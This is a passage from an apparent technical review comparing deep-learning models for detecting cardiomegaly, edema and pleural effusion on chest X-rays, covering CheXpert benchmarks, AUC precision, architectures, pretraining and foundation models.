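Irvin and colleagues did make that comparison, on the 500 CheXpert test studies. For each finding, they handled uncertain labels in the way that had worked best on the 200 validation studies. They treated these labels as a separate third class for cardiomegaly and effusion, and as present for edema. The model's score was the average output of 30 saved versions of the network. Its AUC was 0.97 for effusion, 0.85 for atelectasis, and at least 0.90 for cardiomegaly, edema and consolidation.

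Three radiologists who were not on the reference panel read the same studies. A radiologist who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one false-positive rate, so their result is a single point on the graph, while the model's results form a curve. For example, if a radiologist catches 70% of enlarged hearts and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, and the model catches 78% at the threshold where it also flags 10% of normal hearts, the model's curve passes above the radiologist's point.

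| Finding | Radiologists below the model's curve |
|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 3 of 3 |
| Edema | 3 of 3 |
| Pleural effusion | 3 of 3 |
| Consolidation | 2 of 3 |
| Atelectasis | 0 of 3 |

The precision-recall curves gave the same result for the three cardiac findings, but the model did not beat the three radiologists' majority vote on any of them.

This is good evidence that a network trained on labels extracted from radiology reports can match individual radiologists at recognizing these signs in films from the same hospital. It is weaker evidence that the network outperforms them, because Irvin and colleagues ran no significance test and the radiologists lacked the patient history and earlier films they would normally use. The radiologists' majority vote may also be a fairer comparison than any single radiologist, since the model's score was itself an average of 30 networks.

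Two details of the design favored the model slightly. First, a curve above a point shows that some threshold would have beaten the radiologist on these films, but a hospital has to choose its threshold in advance. Second, three of the five radiologists on the reference panel had also labeled the validation studies used to choose the final model. The model may therefore have been tuned a little to their habits, while the three competing radiologists were not.

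Three readers are also too few to represent the profession. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three readers answered 80 questions about chest X-rays, with accuracies of 81%, 74% and 59%. Whether a model appears better or worse than a human reader could therefore depend on which reader it is compared with.

### The CheXpert leaderboard and CheXzero

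The Stanford ML Group ran a public competition on the same 500 studies, keeping the labels secret and ranking models by their average AUC over the five findings in the table above. Stanford's own baseline scored 0.907 in January 2019. The best entry, DeepAUC, scored 0.930 in August 2020, the same to three decimals as an entry from Vingroup in Vietnam a year earlier. Most of the leading entries were ensembles, which average several networks. The best entry labeled as a single model scored 0.918.

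The leaderboard also lists the number of radiologists below each model's curve, apparently averaged over the five findings. The figure for Stanford's baseline is 1.8, but in the 2019 paper the radiologists fall below the curve in 11 of 15 comparisons, an average of 2.2 per finding. The published account does not explain the difference. A couple of those comparisons may have been close enough for a small change in the model or the counting to reverse them.

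CheXzero learned without extracted labels. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained it on 377,110 pairs of images and reports from MIMIC-CXR to predict which report belongs to which image. To check an X-ray for an enlarged heart, the model compares the image with the phrases "cardiomegaly" and "no cardiomegaly" and turns the two similarities into a probability. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labeled examples of the finding. The team did use labeled CheXpert validation studies to pick the ten best saved versions of the model, and averaged their outputs to get the final score.

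CheXzero's average AUC on the 500 studies was 0.889, about 0.04 below the best leaderboard entry. It was trained on films from Boston and tested on films from Stanford, so this was also an external validation, a harder test than the other entries had.

Tiu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with the three benchmark radiologists, and they reported confidence intervals. For cardiomegaly, CheXzero's F1 score was 0.743 and the radiologists' average was 0.678, a difference of 0.065 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.115). The F1 differences for edema and effusion were not significant. The cardiomegaly difference was also not significant when measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of yes-or-no accuracy. Any advantage over these three radiologists in detecting cardiomegaly is probably small.

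### Results from 2025 and 2026

The CXR-LT challenge, which began in 2023, focuses on rare findings ("LT" stands for long-tailed, meaning a few findings are common and many are rare). Its first edition used MIMIC-CXR with 26 labels mined from reports, and the winner's average AUC was 0.850. In 2025, Sloan and colleagues reached 0.916 on that benchmark with their CaMCheX system. CaMCheX's AUC was 0.951 for both edema and effusion, 0.843 for cardiomegaly and 0.701 for enlarged cardiomediastinum. On the original 14 MIMIC-CXR labels, it averaged 0.934, compared with 0.806 for the best earlier model they list.

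CaMCheX uses the patient's vital signs and the clinical indication (the note explaining why the doctor ordered the X-ray) as well as the images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of image-only models. Sloan and colleagues measured what each input added.

| Input | Average AUC, 26 labels |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.837 |
| All images in the study | 0.859 |
| All images and the indication | 0.903 |
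| All images, the indication and vital signs | 0.916 |
| The indication alone, no image | 0.745 |

More than two thirds of the gain over a single image came from information outside the images. Radiologists normally have this information, so using it is legitimate. But the indication, which is the doctor's stated reason for the X-ray, can name the finding that the system is supposed to detect. One example from Sloan and colleagues describes a man with "bilateral pleural effusions" who had just had them drained. A high score for effusion therefore partly measures how well the system reads the doctor's note.

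The latest edition moved to PadChest, the Spanish collection. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 1,400 films with 30 findings. The labels were first taken from the written reports, and radiologists then checked them against the images. The winning team's average AUC was 0.926, and the runner-up's was 0.919.

The organizers ranked teams by average precision, an estimate of the AUPRC. The winner scored 0.585, far ahead of the runner-up's 0.483. Almost all of this lead came from five findings: emphysema, hydropneumothorax, pneumothorax, air under the skin, and free air in the abdomen. The two teams nearly tied on cardiomegaly (0.757 and 0.749), and the runner-up was slightly ahead on effusion (0.823 to 0.820). The challenge therefore provides little evidence about which system is better at detecting cardiac findings.

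General-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text, have done worse where researchers have scored them by AUC. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, had an AUC of 0.587 for enlarged cardiomediastinum on CheXpert. The paper's own system, DiagCoT, which learned from radiology reports, reached 0.685 on that label but averaged only 0.628 over all 14 labels, far below ordinary classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL is several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so its result is a poor guide to what they can do.

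Part of the problem may be the format of such models' answers. *CheXpercept* (2026), a benchmark that includes cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, accepts only "Yes" or "No" for whether a finding is present. Without a probability, a model's results give one point on the ROC graph instead of a curve. Joining that point to the graph's bottom-left and top-right corners gives an AUC equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity would get 0.75, even if it could rank the films better than that.

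### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The table lists the main results. "Reports" means labels mined from reports, and a dash means the value is not listed with the AUC. The numbers of positives for ChestX-ray14 are estimated as a fifth of those in the whole collection, because the test sets were a random fifth of it.

| Finding | Model | Training data | Test set | Reference standard | Positives | AUC | 95% interval |
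|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | ResNet-50, 2017 | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | Reports | about 550 | 0.81 | – |
| Cardiomegaly | CheXNet, 2017 | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | Reports | about 550 | 0.925 | – |
| Cardiomegaly | Stanford baseline, 2019 | CheXpert | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | at least 0.90 | – |
| Cardiomegaly | CheXzero, 2022 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | 0.906 | 0.876–0.930 |
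| Cardiomegaly | CaMCheX, 2025 | MIMIC-CXR and others | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | – | 0.843 | – |
| Edema | CheXNet, 2017 | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | Reports | about 460 | 0.888 | – |
| Edema | Stanford baseline, 2019 | CheXpert | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | at least 0.90 | – |
| Edema | CheXzero, 2022 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | 0.897 | 0.864–0.928 |
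| Edema | CaMCheX, 2025 | MIMIC-CXR and others | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | – | 0.951 | – |
| Effusion | CheXNet, 2017 | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | Reports | about 2,660 | 0.864 | – |
| Effusion | Stanford baseline, 2019 | CheXpert | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | 0.97 | – |
| Effusion | CheXzero, 2022 | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | 0.932 | 0.906–0.955 |
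| Effusion | CaMCheX, 2025 | MIMIC-CXR and others | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | – | 0.951 | – |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | CaMCheX, 2025 | MIMIC-CXR and others | MIMIC-CXR | Reports | – | 0.701 | – |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | DiagCoT, 2025 | Reports, then CheXpert | CheXpert | CheXpert's labels | – | 0.685 | – |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 2025 | General | CheXpert | CheXpert's labels | – | 0.587 | – |
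| Average of 5 findings | DeepAUC, 2020 | CheXpert | CheXpert, 500 studies | Five radiologists | – | 0.930 | – |
| Average of 30 findings | CXR-LT winner, 2026 | PadChest, MIMIC-CXR | PadChest, 1,400 films | Radiologist-reviewed reports | – | 0.926 | 0.915–0.932 |

CheXNet, from 2017, has the highest score in the table for detecting enlarged hearts, well above that of a 2025 system that is given more images at higher resolution, along with the doctor's note. This is more likely because the tests differ in difficulty than because CheXNet is the better detector. Only 2.5% of ChestX-ray14's films have a cardiomegaly label, compared with 17% of MIMIC-CXR's studies. If the label in ChestX-ray14 mostly marks obvious cases, a network can separate them from the rest more easily.

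A model's AUC depends on the reference labels, even when the images and the model's predictions stay the same. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), people labeled 650 studies from the images and, separately, from the reports. Pleural effusion was present in 136 studies according to the final image-based labels, while one person working from the reports marked it in 92.

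Papers that test models on CheXpert don't all use the same images and labels. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* uses 29,318 CheXpert images with labels extracted from radiology reports, counting uncertain findings as absent, instead of the 500 studies that radiologists labeled. Results for the same model can then differ widely. Tiu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.534 for GLoRIA, an earlier model trained on images and reports, but *SentZero* (2026) lists it at 0.750. CheXzero falls from 0.889 to 0.56 in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), which used the same procedure for preparing images and matching labels for every model. A score that low suggests that the procedure suited CheXzero badly. The same paper warns that some public versions of another model, CXR-CLIP, had CheXpert in their training data,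 so their CheXpert scores would not show how well they perform on new films.

### How precise is an AUC from 500 studies?

When two models do take the same test, the remaining question is whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. The standard error measures how much an AUC would typically vary if someone repeated the test on new patients from the same hospital. Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation in 1982. For an AUC of A, with P positive and N negative studies,

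SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (N − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (P × N)

For an AUC of 0.90 with 100 positives among the 500 studies, the numerator is 0.09 + 99 × 0.0082 + 399 × 0.0426, or about 17.9. Dividing by 100 × 400 gives 0.00045, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.021. Irvin and colleagues do not state how many of the 500 studies show an enlarged heart, so the table gives results for three possible counts. The first matches the 12% rate in CheXpert's training labels.

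| Positive studies out of 500 | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.027 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.86–0.94 |
| 150 | 0.018 | 0.87–0.93 |

CheXzero's published interval for cardiomegaly implies a standard error of about 0.014, somewhat smaller than these estimates. The approximation tends to overestimate standard errors, and the test set may contain more enlarged hearts than the training labels suggest.

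The standard error of an AUC depends more on the number of positive studies than on the total. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) uses a test set of 1,349 studies, but only 45 are labeled positive for edema. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.90 for edema on this test set would have a standard error of 0.031, larger than any in the table.

The leaderboard averages five AUCs, which reduces the error. If the errors are independent, CheXzero's five published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for the average. The top ten entries are all within 0.003 of each other.

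That comparison is too pessimistic, though, because every model faced the same 500 studies. If the sample happened to contain unusually easy films, all the scores rose together. For two models with the same standard error, and a correlation r between their errors,

SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two AUCs is 0.004, so a gap would need to be about 0.008 to be statistically significant. The leaderboard does not report the correlations, but r would have to be about 0.985 for a gap of 0.003 to be significant. The gap of 0.023 between DeepAUC and Stanford's baseline is probably real, but the order of the top ten is almost no evidence of which models are better. Correlation between AUCs also explains how Irvin and colleagues could find a significant difference of 0.026 between two policies for cardiomegaly on only 200 studies,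 where each AUC alone had a standard error of about 0.03.

Picking the highest score from a long list adds another bias. The leaderboard has 48 entries at 0.920 or above. If 48 equally good models were tested, with r = 0.9, the highest score would on average be about 0.006 above the typical score by chance. The actual gap between the highest and median scores among these entries is also 0.006. Some of the entries may be better than others, but the scores alone are not enough to show this.

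Larger test sets greatly reduce this kind of error. On 39,053 PadChest films, CheXzero's AUC for cardiomegaly was 0.898, with an interval of 0.894 to 0.903. For test sets with report-mined labels, however, the interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for errors in the labels. Collecting more films with the same label errors would narrow the interval without making the AUC more accurate.

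## Controlled comparisons of network architectures

Researchers need controlled comparisons to find out which network reads chest X-rays best. These comparisons change one thing at a time, such as the network, its pretraining or the image resolution, and keep the training data and other settings the same. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) notes that most studies test only one or two networks, under training conditions that vary from study to study. In existing controlled comparisons, replacing one modern network with another often changes the average AUC by about 0.01 or less. Changing the pretraining or training settings can have a larger effect.

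### How the networks differ

The filters in a convolutional network are small, often 3 × 3 pixels, which suits local signs such as the thin lines of early edema. A second layer of 3 × 3 filters covers 5 × 5 pixels of the original image, and the network also shrinks the image between stages, so deeper layers cover more of it. Judging heart size requires comparing two borders that are far apart, which only the deeper layers can do.

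ResNet makes very deep networks trainable by adding each block's input x back to its output, so that the block computes

y = x + F(x)

A block with nothing useful to contribute can leave x almost unchanged. DenseNet goes further and gives each layer the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block:

x_l = F([x_0, x_1, …, x_(l−1)])

In a DenseNet, the later layers that respond to larger shapes can still use the fine edges that the early layers detect. Reusing features also keeps the network small. DenseNet-121 has about 7 million weights, compared with about 26 million in ResNet-50.

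EfficientNet came from an automated search for a network that classifies everyday photographs accurately with little computation. Its larger versions increase the number of layers, the number of filters and the image size together, in fixed proportions. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that uses several design choices from transformers and has larger filters, 7 × 7 pixels.

A vision transformer (ViT) has no sliding filters. The common ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer it computes a relevance score s_ij for every pair of patches i and j, and converts the scores into weights:

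w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A transformer layer updates each patch's numbers with a weighted average of information from all the patches, so even the first layer can relate the left border of the heart to the right one. But a transformer has to learn from data that neighboring pixels usually belong together, which a convolutional network assumes from the start, so the transformer tends to need more pretraining. It also needs a lot of computation at high resolution, because it compares every pair of patches. A 512 × 512 image has 1,024 patches, and therefore 27 times as many pairs as a 224 × 224 image.

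### Early comparisons on CheXpert

In *Comparing Different Deep Learning Architectures for Classification of Chest Radiographs*, Bressem, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained 15 convolutional networks on CheXpert and tested them on 202 frontal films that radiologists had labeled. They trained each network five times with a batch size of 16 and five times with a batch size of 32. Batch size is the number of images a network processes before each time it adjusts its weights. The table gives the range of AUCs for cardiomegaly within each family of networks.

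| Family | Networks | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 0.797–0.810 | 0.822–0.840 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.794–0.817 | 0.816–0.834 |
| VGG | 3 | 0.752–0.786 | 0.762–0.790 |
| SqueezeNet | 2 | 0.755–0.764 | 0.769–0.789 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

ResNets and DenseNets did better than the three older or smaller designs. Among the nine ResNets and DenseNets, the best and worst AUCs were 0.024 apart at the larger batch size. Doubling the batch size raised their AUCs by the same amount on average, so this minor training setting mattered as much as the choice of network. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, because only about 67 of the films showed an enlarged heart.

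Bressem and colleagues concluded that small networks can match or beat deep ones. The AUCs support this for ResNet-34, which had the highest AUC for cardiomegaly. The claim for AlexNet and VGG-16 depends on the AUPRC figures, which appear to contain an error. The paper reports an AUC of 0.937 and an AUPRC of 0.591 for ResNet-152 on pleural effusion, but when 32% of films are positive, that AUC implies an AUPRC of at least about 0.70.

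A year later, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (*CheXtransfer*, 2021) trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. They averaged the AUC over six labels, including cardiomegaly, edema and effusion. With pretraining, all 16 networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.013. Without pretraining, scores ranged from 0.814 to 0.866. Pretraining added about 0.015 on average and helped small networks most. MobileNetV2, the smallest, gained 0.040.

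Ke and colleagues found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its AUC on CheXpert (rank correlation 0.06). Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.97 for tasks that mostly involved everyday photographs. Ke and colleagues suspected that automated search had fitted networks such as EfficientNet too closely to ImageNet, since older designs usually did better on X-rays. Their results for pretrained networks don't clearly show this pattern, because the best and worst of the 16 were both EfficientNets.

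Later studies have mostly confirmed that standard convolutional networks perform about equally well. DenseNet-121, which Irvin and colleagues chose in 2019 after trying four networks, was still the best of five ImageNet-pretrained networks in a November 2026 comparison. But neither of the early studies included transformers or networks pretrained on chest X-rays.

### DINOv3 pretraining and image resolution

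*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using 816,183 frontal films from seven collections. Six of these, including CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and a set from intensive-care units in Aachen, Germany, were mainly of adults. The seventh was of children in Vietnam.

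The study compared two networks of similar size, ViT-B/16 (86 million weights) and ConvNeXt-B (89 million), after different kinds of pretraining. The pretraining was either ordinary training on ImageNet's labels or one of two methods from Meta that need no labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3. None of it used medical images. In DINO pretraining, a "student" network processes one crop of a photograph and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that processes another crop. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. DINOv3 adds a step that keeps the similarities between patches stable during long training, and another that adapts the network to larger images.

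The team then trained every network on each X-ray collection with the same learning rate, loss function and image alterations. The table shows the average AUC over ten labels.

| Network | Pretraining | CheXpert, 224 pixels | CheXpert, 512 pixels | MIMIC-CXR, 224 pixels | MIMIC-CXR, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.797 | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.814 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
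| ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.825 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 0.795 | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| ConvNeXt-B | DINOv3 | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.827 |

At 224 pixels, DINOv3 was no better than DINOv2 on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. At 512 pixels, it was better by 0.005 on CheXpert and 0.013 on MIMIC-CXR. ConvNeXt-B with DINOv3 at 512 pixels had the highest score in all six adult collections, though in the Aachen set the transformer's score was the same after rounding. In the children's collection, the five combinations were within 0.005 of each other at 512 pixels, and no pretraining method was significantly better than another.

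ConvNeXt-B seems slightly better than ViT-B/16 in adults overall, though not in every comparison. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe it as consistently better. With DINOv3 at 512 pixels, its advantage ranged from zero to 0.010. At 224 pixels there were exceptions, the largest in VinDr-CXR, where ViT-B/16 led by 0.022.

Raising the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels did not change the average best AUC for cardiomegaly, which stayed at 0.887 across the adult collections (95% interval for the change, −0.005 to 0.005). The AUC rose by 0.004 for effusion and by 0.035 for small lesions such as nodules. This makes sense because the heart is large. If a film is 40 cm across, one pixel at 224 × 224 covers 1.8 mm. Misjudging the heart's width by one pixel changes the cardiothoracic ratio by only about 0.006 in a chest 30 cm wide, whereas a 5 mm nodule is less than three pixels across.

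At 512 pixels, DINOv3 scored 0.005 higher than DINOv2 for cardiomegaly, but the interval for the difference included zero. The team did not list edema in its summary of resolution effects.

Increasing image resolution to 1,024 pixels improved the score in only 2 of 15 tests, both with ConvNeXt-B on MIMIC-CXR. On ChestX-ray14, the score of a transformer pretrained with DINOv2 fell by 0.066. The training settings may partly explain these results, because the team cut the batch size from 64 to 16 to fit the larger images into memory but kept the learning rate the same. Each pass through the training data also took about eight times as long for the transformer and nearly four times as long for ConvNeXt-B.

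A much bigger network did not help when its weights were frozen (kept fixed during training). The team trained only a small classifier on the output of a DINOv3 model with 7 billion weights. This reached 0.789 on CheXpert at 512 pixels, well below the 0.825 of the fully trained ConvNeXt-B.

### Foundation models pretrained on chest X-rays

Pretraining on chest X-rays instead of photographs dates back to at least 2018, when *Deep Learning for Grading Cardiomegaly Severity* described training a VGG-16 network on a very large set of chest X-rays before training it to recognize enlarged hearts. Among recent foundation models, Ark+ learned from the expert labels of many collections, while RAD-DINO and EVA-X learned without task-specific labels. RAD-DINO applies DINOv2's method to about 840,000 chest X-rays, according to *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025). EVA-X learned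 to fill in hidden parts of about 520,000 unlabeled films from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, compared the small version of EVA-X, a transformer with 22 million weights, with five networks pretrained on ImageNet. They tested on ChestX-ray14's official test set of 25,596 films and tried two training recipes. The "shared" recipe gives extra weight to positive and difficult examples and blends pairs of training images. The "EVA-X" recipe uses plain binary cross-entropy and larger batches, without blending. When used to train EVA-X, this recipe also updates the early layers more slowly than the late ones.

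| Network | Pretraining | AUC, shared recipe | AUC, EVA-X recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| CoAtNet-0 (convolutions and attention) | ImageNet | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | ImageNet | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.787 | 0.785 |
| EVA-X, small | Chest X-rays | 0.798 | 0.828 |

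The shared-recipe figure for ViT-B/16 comes from a second run with a lower learning rate, because training broke down in the first.

With the EVA-X recipe, the foundation model's AUC was 0.023 higher than DenseNet-121's (95% interval 0.019 to 0.027). It was also higher than that of the average of all five ImageNet networks, which together have ten times as many weights. With the shared recipe, the foundation model had a lower AUC than DenseNet-121. Switching recipes changed its AUC by 0.030, more than the gap between the best and worst ImageNet networks under either recipe. A researcher who tried only the shared recipe would have seen no benefit from chest X-ray pretraining.

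EVA-X also differs from the other networks in design, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of pretraining. But an ordinary transformer pretrained on photographs came last under both recipes, which suggests that most of EVA-X's lead comes from pretraining on X-rays. Some of those X-rays came from the same hospital as the test films, although EVA-X's developers excluded the test films from pretraining. The results are averages over 14 findings, so they do not show how large the lead is for enlarged hearts.

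Differences between foundation models are often small. In *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025) trained the same simple classifiers on the output of CXR-Foundation and MedImageInsight. MedImageInsight was slightly better on most tasks. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), Ark+ and RAD-DINO with frozen weights scored 0.939 and 0.935 on X-rays that showed a chest tube, but 0.483 and 0.517 on X-rays without one. The presence of a chest tube affected the scores far more than the choice of model did.

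### Training with few labels

Foundation models should help most when labeled films are scarce, because they already have useful features and only have to learn how these relate to a diagnosis. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) tested this on MIMIC-CXR in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model*. They froze three foundation models and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, then trained a simple classifier on the output of each. Of the foundation models, RAD-DINO was pretrained on images alone, and XrayCLIP and XraySigLIP on images paired with text.

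The team started with as few as five positive films, repeated each experiment ten times, and fitted a curve to the results:

AUC(n) = α − β/n^γ

Here n is the number of positive films, α is the level at which the AUC flattens, and β and γ describe how far below that level it starts and how quickly it rises. They used the early part of the curve to estimate how many positive films each model would need to reach an AUC of 0.90.

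| Model | Enlarged heart: AUC with all training films | Enlarged heart: films needed for 0.90 | Edema: AUC with all training films | Edema: films needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.63 | over 1 million | 0.85 | 510 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.71 | over 1 million | 0.77 | 107,000 |
| XrayCLIP | 0.86 | 4,439 | – | – |
| XraySigLIP | 0.86 | 2,365 | 1.00 | 15 |

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive films are often enough. That seems true for edema with XraySigLIP, but even the best model would need thousands for an enlarged heart.

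The design probably makes heart size look harder to learn than it is. During training, the team randomly cropped films to between 3% and 33% of their original size, and crops that small rarely contain the whole heart. Freezing ResNet-50 also makes it a weak baseline, since in practice researchers retrain the whole network.

The two models trained with text may have had another advantage, because the test labels came from radiology reports similar to those used in their training. This could help explain why the results contradict earlier ones. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) says that models trained on images alone classify chest X-rays better than those trained with text, and RAD-DINO outperformed several image-text models when it came out. The evidence that foundation models reduce the number of labelled images needed is therefore reasonably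 good for some findings, but it doesn't settle which kind of pretraining is best for detecting heart conditions.

### Measuring the heart or classifying the film

A program can detect cardiomegaly by predicting the label directly or by measuring the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Sogancioglu, Murphy and colleagues compared the two approaches on films from ChestX-ray14 in *Cardiomegaly Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2020). They trained one network to outline the heart and lungs, using 778 films that people had outlined, and computed the ratio from the network's outlines. They also trained a classifier on about 65,000 films labeled only as showing an enlarged heart or not. The ratio reached an AUC of 0.977 and the classifier 0.941.

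The two methods differ in more than architecture, including their training data, so the gap of 0.036 is not an architecture effect. It is still larger than most of the differences between networks in this section. Outlining a heart takes longer than giving a yes-or-no label, but it provides the heart's exact boundary, so the network doesn't have to learn which of thousands of pixels matter from the label alone. Measuring the heart also keeps the network from learning the quirks of labels extracted from radiology reports.

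Doctors can also check a measurement. If the program reports a ratio of 0.56, a radiologist can look at the outlines to see whether they wrongly include a pad of fat as part of the heart. A hospital can also change the cut-off without retraining anything. The classifier, however, needs no outlines, and the same network can detect edema and effusion, which no single width can capture. It might also work better when fluid hides the heart's border, because it can use other cues in the film.

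The measuring approach has the same weaknesses as the ratio. Grand Challenge's *CXR Cardiomegaly Detection*, the public page for Sogancioglu's program, says that the developers trained it on PA films, not bedside ones, and intended it only for research. Simkus and colleagues' comparison with MRI showed that even a perfect measurement would miss many enlarged left ventricles.

### How much the random seed matters

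Training a network involves chance, for instance in the order of the training films. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing it gives a slightly different network. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained CheXNet 50 times, changing only the order of the training films. On 22,433 test films, the middle 95% (approximately) of the AUCs spanned 0.012 for cardiomegaly, 0.010 for edema and 0.004 for effusion. On a smaller test set of 792 films, the span for cardiomegaly grew to 0.037.

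If two equally good networks each vary this much, a gap of up to about 0.008 for cardiomegaly on the large test set could easily be due to chance. Scores averaged over many findings vary less. Seelaboyina and Khan trained EVA-X and DenseNet-121 three times each, and their scores varied by 0.001 and 0.004, far less than the gap between the two networks.

Some models' scores vary much more with the random seed than others'. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), the foundation models RadJEPA and CheXWorld both scored 0.616 with one seed. Averaged over three other seeds, RadJEPA's score hardly changed, while CheXWorld's fell to 0.579. The *RadJEPA* paper (2026) reports that RAD-DINO's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.001 over five seeds on VinDr-CXR but 0.006 on another dataset.

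One weakness of the DINOv3 study is that its confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of test films but not in training. One of its side experiments suggests that chance in training can have a large effect. The team deliberately corrupted some of the labels on VinDr-CXR's 15,000 training films. With ImageNet pretraining, the transformer's AUC was 0.772 with a corruption rate of 20% and 0.807 with 40%. More wrong labels should not improve a network, so the rise probably reflects chance in training or in which labels were changed.

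A single patient's result may vary from network to network even when the AUC is stable. In Zech's experiment, the highest probability of cardiomegaly that the 50 networks gave a film was typically about 20 times the lowest. The AUC doesn't reflect this variation because some films move up the ranking as others move down. Averaging the predictions of ten networks reduced the relative variation for cardiomegaly by about two thirds, so a hospital that wants consistent results might gain more from averaging several versions of one network than from finding a slightly better one.

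### Have foundation models pulled ahead?

The table lists the main effects. They come from different datasets and label sets, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| What changed | Comparison | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 16 ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks (Ke and colleagues) | 0.013 from worst to best |
| Network | ConvNeXt-B against ViT-B/16, both with DINOv3, 512 pixels, adults (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.000 to 0.010 |
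| Pretraining | ImageNet against none (Ke and colleagues) | 0.015 on average |
| Pretraining | DINOv3 against ImageNet, 512 pixels, adults (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Pretraining and network | EVA-X against DenseNet-121 (Seelaboyina and Khan) | 0.023 |
| Resolution | 512 against 224 pixels, adults (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.011 typically; 0.000 for cardiomegaly |
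| Training recipe | Two recipes for EVA-X (Seelaboyina and Khan) | 0.030 |
| Random seed | CheXNet, cardiomegaly (Zech and colleagues) | spread of 0.012 |

The best evidence that foundation models now outperform convolutional networks is EVA-X's lead of 0.023 in AUC over DenseNet-121. EVA-X led with every random seed, and it is a small network that takes little compute to run. A gain of that size can matter to patients. If the scores of people with and without a finding follow bell curves of equal width, raising the AUC from 0.805 to 0.828 raises sensitivity from 47% to 52% at a specificity of 90%, so the program would catch five more of every 100 people with the finding. Transformers in general do not outperform convolutional networks, since those pretrained on photographs mostly did no better.

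By the same calculation, a typical difference between architectures, about 0.005, would mean catching only one more person in 100. A badly chosen threshold can easily outweigh that gain. For cardiomegaly, neither higher resolution nor DINOv3 clearly improved on older methods.

The evidence favors a foundation model pretrained on chest X-rays for average performance across findings, provided that developers tune its training properly. For an enlarged heart, none of these studies shows a convincing gain over a well-trained DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017. Sogancioglu's results suggest that better training labels would help more than a newer network.

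## Tests at hospitals the models were not trained on

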